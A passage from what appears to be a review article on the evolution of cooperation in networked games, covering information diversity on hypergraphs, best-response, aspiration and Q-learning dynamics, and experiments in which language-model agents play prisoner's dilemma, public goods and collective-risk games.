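D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1).

An agent who consults three peers in each of three groups has nine peers in all. Whichever one we pick first, six of the other eight come from a different group, so D = 6/8. The network and the rule together determine the outcome of the linear public goods game. One can rearrange the condition that Lin and colleagues derived for it into

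(r/m − 1) + D(r − 1)/[(k − 1)(m − 1)] > 0.

With c = 1, the first term is the contributor's return on its own contribution minus the cost. It is negative as long as the game is a dilemma. The second term is the advantage contributors get from being near one another, and it is zero if all the consulted peers belong to the same group.

When an agent consults a contributor and a defector, the contributor has on average one more contributing co-player in its other groups than the defector does. The contributor loses this advantage if the two share a group, because the defector then has the contributor as a co-player, but keeps it if they come from different groups. The same difference exists between competing with direct neighbours and competing with agents two steps away.

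The table gives the results for agents who belong to three groups of four.

| Groups sampled, s | Peers in each, q | Information diversity, D | Critical synergy factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.96 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from consulting a second group. Consulting one member of each of two groups promotes cooperation more than consulting all nine co-players. Consulting more members of the same groups slightly raises the threshold, because more of the comparisons are then between members of the same group. An agent that consults only one peer in total copies that peer regardless of payoffs, which results in neutral drift.

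The candidates can also include the agent's own strategy. This lowers D to (sq − q)/(sq + 1), because the agent belongs to every group it samples and so shares a group with each peer. When all nine co-players are candidates, adding the agent lowers D from 0.75 to 0.6 and raises the critical synergy factor from 3.0 to 3.14. When the only candidates are the agent and one peer, the rule is pairwise comparison, D is 0, and the critical synergy factor is 4.

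The framework also explains why, in pairwise networks, the number of neighbours an agent consults makes no difference as long as the agent ignores its own payoff. Each link is a group of two, so any two of the agent's neighbours come from different groups. With the agent's own payoff excluded, D is always 1.

### Other games and irregular groups

Lin and colleagues proved that, on these regular hypergraphs, higher information diversity favours cooperation in every two-strategy social dilemma. If a rule with lower D favours cooperation in a game, a rule with higher D also does, and there are always games in which only the rule with higher D favours it. Networks in general cannot be ranked this way, because one network can be better than another for cooperation in some games and worse in others.

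The update rule can change whether a network helps cooperation. In multi-player snowdrift games, hypergraphs where each agent belonged to a limited number of groups had a higher threshold than a well-mixed population when D was low, but a lower threshold when D was high enough.

The proof relies on an approximation that ignores overlaps between groups beyond a single shared member. To test it, Lin and colleagues simulated populations with seven combinations of s and q, estimating each fixation probability from ten million runs. The predicted thresholds matched the simulations well when every agent belonged to six groups of four. Higher diversity still lowered the threshold on less regular hypergraphs, including US Senate committees and classes of pharmaceutical drugs. In one set with groups of very unequal sizes, sampling two peers from each of two groups instead of two from one group lowered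 the threshold by 12–14%, depending on the game.

### Do the two studies agree?

Wang, Yi and colleagues divide the synergy factor by group size, whereas Lin and colleagues do not. For groups of four, this division converts the thresholds of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.8 to 1, 0.75 and 0.7.

The two studies agree about rules that pick a single group at random. In the framework of Lin and colleagues, these rules have a D of 0 and, in a very large population, a relative threshold of 1, however the agent chooses within the group. In a population of 100 with groups of four, the threshold is 99/96, or about 1.03. Contributors then need a slightly higher synergy factor than the one at which contributing already benefits the contributor, which fits the finding that such rules hinder cooperation. This result may also explain why the hypergraphs of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues behaved so much like well-mixed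 populations, since the agents in them also looked at only one random group at a time.

Lin and colleagues recommend consulting one member of each of at least two groups, while Wang, Yi and colleagues found the lowest threshold when agents copy a random member of a successful group. These findings may not conflict, because Lin and colleagues did not analyse the second rule. In the rules they analysed, agents sample groups at random, and payoffs affect only the choice between individual peers.

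The same weak-selection calculation works for the rule that compares groups. If agents judge a group by the average payoff of its members, counting what those members earn in all their groups, selection favours contributing when

(r/m − 1) + (r − 1)/(k − 1) > 0.

With three groups of four, r only has to exceed 2.0, or 0.5 on the relative scale. Clustering gives an advantage m − 1 times as large as under the best rule in Lin and colleagues' family, because the defectors' lead over contributors in the same group no longer affects who gets copied. If agents judge a group only by what its members earn inside it, any r above 1 is enough, since a group with more contributors always earns more in total.

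Two other kinds of rule are also outside the framework. In the model of Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, agents compare themselves with the group member who has the highest payoff, so their choice doesn't depend on everyone's fitness. Sheng and colleagues also analyse rules under which an agent responds to the mix of strategies in a whole group rather than to a single role model. These agents may be conformists, who favour the majority strategy, or novelty seekers, who favour the rarer one. Both tendencies affect how a rare strategy spreads, even if payoffs play no part.

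Lin and colleagues suggest testing information diversity in experiments that vary how many groups a participant can consult and how many members of each. The effect may not appear in people, because every threshold for s and q depends on the assumption that agents tend to copy higher earners, whereas participants in the earlier experiments responded only weakly to their neighbours' earnings.

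## Agents that learn from their own payoffs, and language-model agents

In the copying models, a network helps cooperators because copying makes neighbours alike, so cooperators often have cooperating neighbours. Agents can also change their behaviour without copying anyone, either by working out which action would give the highest payoff or by keeping actions that have given high payoffs and dropping those that have not. Their neighbours still affect their payoffs, but cooperators no longer cluster through copying, and most of the benefit of a network then disappears in the prisoner's dilemma.

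### Best response

Under best response, an agent looks at its neighbours' last actions and picks the action that would earn it the most if they repeated those actions. In a prisoner's dilemma this is always defection, on any network and however large b is. For example, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators on a square lattice earns 4(b − c) in the donation game but would earn 4b by defecting, so it defects as soon as it can revise its action.

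In the linear public goods game, best responders contribute only if they get back more from a contribution than they put in. On the four-neighbour lattice this requires r above 5, whereas agents who copy under the death-birth rule need only 3.57. On the star with nine leaves at r = 3.5, by contrast, copying favours defection, but best responders all contribute because doing so raises each agent's own payoff.

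Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, found in simulations that the network has little effect under best response in most games. The exception was coordination games on lattices, where clusters form and spread.

In a stag hunt with R = 6, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, played in a large well-mixed population, cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting only if more than 40% of the others cooperate. On the four-neighbour lattice, an agent cooperates if at least two of its neighbours do. A 2 × 2 block of cooperators survives because each member has two cooperating neighbours, and a defector adjacent to two such blocks switches to cooperation. Cooperation can spread this way even if fewer than 40% of agents cooperate at the start. If the payoffs made three cooperating neighbours necessary, the agents at the corners of every block would defect, and defection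 would spread.

In the snowdrift game, the lattice allows several stable patterns. With b = 2 and c = 1, two-thirds of a well-mixed population cooperate. On the lattice, an agent cooperates if at most two of its four neighbours do. No agent gains by switching in a checkerboard, where half the agents cooperate, or when the agents on every third diagonal defect and the other two-thirds cooperate.

*Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2017) compares best response with proportional imitation in the best-shot game, a volunteer's dilemma in which each agent's payoff depends only on the group it hosts. An agent receives 1 if it or any neighbour contributes, and contributing costs c < 1.

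Imitation leads to the worst possible outcome. A contributor earns 1 − c and a defector beside it earns 1, so contributors copy defectors and never the reverse. In the end nobody contributes and everyone earns 0, although any agent could earn 1 − c by contributing. Best responders contribute exactly when none of their neighbours does. Cimini's approximation gives the long-run share of contributors x on a network with k neighbours per agent as

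x = (1 − x)ᵏ,

or about 28% for four neighbours and 16% for ten. The exact equilibria on a square lattice range from 20% contributors, spaced so that each defector has exactly one contributing neighbour, to a checkerboard with 50%. In all of them everyone receives the benefit and only some agents pay for it, so the average payoff is higher than if everyone contributed.

Cimini also studied a coordination game in which a cooperator loses a fixed amount of payoff and gains a small amount for each cooperating neighbour. On infinitely large scale-free networks, the approximation predicts that some cooperation can last however small this gain is, because a large enough hub has so many cooperating neighbours that its total gain exceeds its loss.

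### Best response with mistakes

Under the logit rule, an agent usually chooses the better action but sometimes makes a mistake. It cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(payoff from cooperating − payoff from defecting)]).

Logit learning uses the same curve as pairwise comparison, but the agent compares the payoffs of two of its own actions instead of comparing its payoff with a neighbour's. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2018), in *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks*, point out that imitators need much less information than logit learners. Imitators only have to know their own payoff and that of someone they meet, while logit learners have to know how the game works.

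The long-run behaviour of logit learners is easy to calculate in a potential game, where a single function Φ of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff when that agent alone switches. Any symmetric pairwise game with two strategies is a potential game on any network, if each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all its links. Φ is then the sum of a value for each link, which is R − T if both agents cooperate, P − S if both defect, and 0 otherwise.

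Suppose two arrangements of the population differ only in one agent's action, and their values of Φ differ by ΔΦ. Under the logit rule, that agent is exp(βΔΦ) times as likely to switch to the arrangement with the higher Φ as to switch back. If one random agent revises at a time, the long-run probability of each arrangement is therefore proportional to exp(βΦ).

In the donation game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by ck whatever its neighbours do, so each agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(βck)), independently of the others. With c = 1 and k = 4, this probability is 40% at β = 0.1 and 2% at β = 1. It does not depend on the benefit b, and all cooperation is due to mistakes.

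In a stag hunt, Φ is highest when everyone does the same. If mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time cooperating if R − T is greater than P − S, which we can also write as

R + S > T + P.

The network affects how long a population of defectors takes to switch to cooperation, even though it does not appear in this condition. With the same payoffs of 6, 3, 2 and 0, an agent on a ring with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour earns 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. A single agent that cooperates by mistake can therefore start the switch, if a neighbour revises its choice before that agent returns to defecting. In a well-mixed population of 100, about 40 agents would have to cooperate by mistake at the same time to start it.

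Unlike logit learners, imitators eventually all settle permanently on the same action. But Zino and colleagues prove that in potential games with large, well-mixed populations, imitators can first stay close to a stable mixture of actions for an extremely long time.

### Aspiration rules

An agent that follows an aspiration rule needs to know only its own payoff. The further this payoff falls below the level the agent aspires to, the more likely the agent is to switch actions. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) classes this as a "purely intrinsic" rule.

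*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* proves that under weak selection, cooperation is more common than defection in the long run if R + S > T + P, on every network and whatever the strengths of its links. This is the same inequality as for logit learners in a stag hunt, and it means that the structure coefficient σ is always 1, whereas under the death-birth rule σ is 5/3 on a large four-neighbour lattice. The result holds even if agents have different aspiration levels and differ in how disappointment affects their chance of switching strategy.

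The proof starts from the case where payoffs have no influence. Agents then switch actions randomly and independently, so each neighbour cooperates half the time and cooperators do not cluster. A cooperator earns (R + S)/2 per neighbour on average, and a defector earns (T + P)/2. Once payoffs have influence, agents are more satisfied with the action that earns more, so they keep it for longer.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, cooperation passed 50% at R = 6 on random, regular and scale-free networks, as predicted. The study also calculated the critical value of R for all 112 connected networks of six agents. When each agent had its own switching function, the critical value stayed the same under the aspiration rule but shifted under copying.

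In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so selection never favours cooperation. At weak selection, though, this has very little effect on how often agents cooperate. In a donation game with c = 1, averaged payoffs and β = 0.01, an agent that switches half the time when its payoff equals its aspiration cooperates 49.9% of the time instead of 50%. Selection can favour cooperation if an agent's aspiration depends on its action. In the donation game, defectors must aspire to at least c more than cooperators do, so that agents are disappointed more often when they defect.

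For games in groups of d players, *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* (2018) gives a similar condition for both well-mixed and structured populations. More than half the agents cooperate if

Σⱼ C(d − 1, j)[a(j) − b(j)] > 0,

where a(j) and b(j) are again the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector with j cooperating co-players, and C(d − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose those j. This is what an agent would gain on average by cooperating if each co-player tossed a coin.

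In groups of five, the linear public goods game passes this test only if r > 5. The threshold game with r = 4, c = 1 and a minimum of three contributors also passes. As the number of contributing co-players, j, rises from 0 to 4, the gains from contributing are −1, −1, 1.4, −0.2 and −0.2, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The weighted sum is 2.4, so most agents contribute. The volunteer's dilemma passes only if v > 16c, a stricter condition than the v > 5c required for copiers in a large well-mixed population, because at least one of four co-players choosing by coin toss nearly always volunteers.

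*Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) had already shown that such results do not depend on the aspiration level in finite, well-mixed populations under weak selection, but that the outcome depends crucially on it in infinitely large populations. The aspiration level also mattered in Cimini and Sánchez's simulations of reinforcement learning, where payoffs had a stronger influence.

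### Q-learning on a network

Reinforcement learners build up an estimate of each action's payoff. Their behaviour can closely resemble that of agents that copy others. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that when two players learn by a simple form of reinforcement, their behaviour follows the replicator equation, although neither player imitates anyone.

*Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and Chen, AAAI 2026) studies agents that use Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The agents play a stochastic game, in which their actions affect which game they play next. Each link between agents is in either a prosperous or a degraded state. In both states, the agents play a donation game with a cost of 0.5, but the benefit of help is 5 in the prosperous state and 1.2 in the degraded one. If both agents on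 a link cooperate, the next state is prosperous with probability 0.8, and if either defects, the probability is 0.3.

For each state s and action a, an agent keeps a value Q(s, a), its estimate of present and future rewards. It chooses actions by the logit rule, with these values in place of known payoffs, and uses the same action on all links in the same state. After each round, it moves the value of the action it took by a small fraction α, the learning rate, towards

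reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state),

averaged over its links in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future.

To describe a large population, Geng and colleagues track how common each combination is of two linked agents' values and the state of their link. On average, a value changes in each round by

α × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × X × δ,

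where p is the chance that a link is in state s, X is the chance that the agent chooses action a, and δ is the average difference between the new estimate and the old one. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the agent's k links is in that state. The neighbours' values also depend on their own neighbours, so the calculation uses pair approximation to cut off this chain. If α is small, the states of the links settle quickly while the agents' values change slowly. One can then calculate the states first, and the learning follows a nearly deterministic path.

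In simulations with 100 agents on a lattice and γ = 0.8, cooperation rose to nearly 100% in both states, as the equations predicted. When the benefit was 1.2 in both states, agents did not learn to cooperate.

The difference comes from the payoffs. Against a neighbour who always cooperates, defecting earns 0.5 more now but lowers the chance of a prosperous next round by 0.5. For two cooperators, that round is worth 3.8 more if it is prosperous, so with γ = 0.8 the future loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.52. Cooperating is better if γ is above about 0.26. Against a neighbour who always defects, cooperating doesn't affect the next state and only loses 0.5. So for agents who care enough about the future, the game is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

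Having more neighbours mainly made agents learn faster, because they received more information per round. It also brought their behaviour closer to that of a population in which all agents are linked to each other. If agents had instead copied others under the death-birth rule, more neighbours would have made cooperation harder.

### Language models in a human experiment

A language-model agent receives a text prompt describing the game and recent events, and plays the action that the model writes in reply. Copying theory applies only if agents also copy the strategies of more successful agents, and most experiments with language models don't include this step.

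In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated Gracia-Lázaro's experiment with nine open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. They used the same two networks, payoffs and sequence of reshuffled neighbours. Each model responded to prompts that listed its neighbours' last choices and earnings. The researchers labelled the two actions green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma.

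The models behaved very differently on the same lattice. Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Versions of Llama 3.1 with altered alignment training differed from the originals. Llama 4 (the version labelled 16x17b) came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the main comparison. The table shows the mean share of rounds in which each player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

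| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Mixed network, fixed neighbours | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Lattice, reshuffled neighbours | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Mixed network, reshuffled neighbours | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. The two networks gave similar results. The match on the lattice is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the model for that match. With reshuffled neighbours, the networks differed by 12 percentage points, compared with three among people. On the mixed network, fixed neighbours lowered cooperation among the agents but raised it among people.

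The agents varied much less than people on the lattice. If identical agents cooperated at random 29% of the time for 51 rounds, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates would be about 0.06, almost the same as for Llama 4. The human players clearly differed from one another by more than chance would produce.

The agents also followed different decision rules from people. On the lattice, people who had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated, but the Llama 4 agents became more likely to. The gap was larger after cooperation, when the agents' chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. This gap shrank to about 25 points when Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents with players who chose at random.

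### Personality prompts and changing links

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave 50 agents personalities from the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types. Most runs used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could treat each neighbour differently. Each prompt described the agent's personality, the neighbour's type, the pair's past rounds and how often the agent's neighbours had cooperated. The agents did not copy strategies, and their personalities never changed.

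In games between two agents, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. The network made a smaller difference. Over 20 rounds, both agents cooperated on 48% of links in a regular network, 42% in a scale-free network and 37% in a network with many random shortcuts. Qiu argues that tight local clusters protect cooperators and that shortcuts expose them to exploitation. But the regular network in these runs had the lowest clustering coefficient, 0.09 compared with 0.14 to 0.34 in the others, so clustering cannot explain its lead.

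Qiu also changed the personalities of the five best-connected agents in the scale-free network. Mutual cooperation was 68% when these hubs had a sociable, caring type, 28% when they had a commanding, goal-driven one, and 44% when all types were assigned at random. Part of this effect is direct, because many of the links involve a hub. The effect also differs from the one in copying models, where others copy a cooperating hub because they see how much it earns.

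When Qiu removed the information about how neighbours had behaved from the prompts, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25%, but removing the history between two players hardly changed it. Cooperation was lower in runs with Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3, but the differences between networks were similar.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) let agents change their links, as in the human experiments where players could drop defectors. Eight agents played 16 rounds, using small or older models (Llama3, Mistral, Gemma3 and Phi3). A cooperator paid $0.05 per neighbour to give each one $0.10. The agents then decided whether to keep, drop or add links. These agents, too, responded to prompts without copying anyone.

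The choice of language model affected cooperation most. When all eight agents used the same model, Mistral always cooperated, while Phi3 cooperated between 32% and 43% of the time, depending on the starting network. Gemma3's cooperation rate ranged from 19% on a small-world network to 76% on a random one. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on random networks to the networks' structure. But in the runs with mixed models, agents on the random network started with 2.5 neighbours on average, compared with 6.25 on the small-world network. An agent with fewer neighbours gives up less by cooperating, so the number of links may explain the higher cooperation.

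Cooperation was 93% when prompts told agents to maximise the wealth of society and 65% under a neutral prompt. It was also high, at 89%, when prompts told agents to maximise their own wealth. Evidently, these models either failed to compute that defecting earns more in a single round or factored in later gains from cooperation. The results of this study and Qiu's do not predict how larger and newer models behave.

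### Populations that copy successful models

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included copying in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for group games, with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and to turn each strategy into code. The code then played the games, so the models did not have to respond in every round.

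In the simulation, each of 512 users has a model and an attitude. Users play 20-round games in random groups, then each compares its earnings with those of one random user and may copy that user. A user who copies adopts the other's model and attitude and draws a new strategy that matches them. This update rule is pairwise comparison, as in the theory, but the population is well mixed.

The users played a public goods game with r = 2, a collective-risk game in which at least half the group must contribute, and a resource game in which a shared stock can run out. The table shows the share of users with a Collective attitude after 2,000 generations and the total payoff, scaled from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

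| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The effect of group size in the public goods game fits the theory, since a contributor gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. If the only strategies were to always contribute or always defect, however, contributors would disappear from the small groups too. Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups happen to contain only Collective users, who then earn a lot. Repetition may also help, since many Collective strategies contribute only if enough others did so in the previous round. The numbers depend on the strength of selection, but larger groups carried a greater risk of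 poor outcomes at every strength they tried.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in another collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing if p is below 50% and exactly 120 units, or 20 per player, if p is above 50%. The agents saw all past contributions and responded to a prompt in each round.

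With the researchers' original prompt, four of the five models contributed about 20 at every positive risk. Four also contributed at zero risk, where contributing helps nobody. The table shows how average contributions changed when the researchers made the prompt's wording neutral and then added a statement that only the player's own payoff mattered.

| | Neutral wording, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
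|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to a fair share at high risk. In 1,000 games with partners who followed fixed rules, the models played the best response in only 186, and in all of those the best response happened to be the fair share. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT could usually identify which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but this hardly affected how they played.

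Huynh and colleagues then calculated what would happen if agents copied more successful models by pairwise comparison. In a population of six, everyone played in the same group, and whoever contributed least earned most. Selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often contributed nothing in the last round and caused its group to miss the target. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, agents also compared earnings across groups, and selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

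The winner changed at a population of seven or eight, and this shift persisted under stronger selection. The winners could change under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the competing models.
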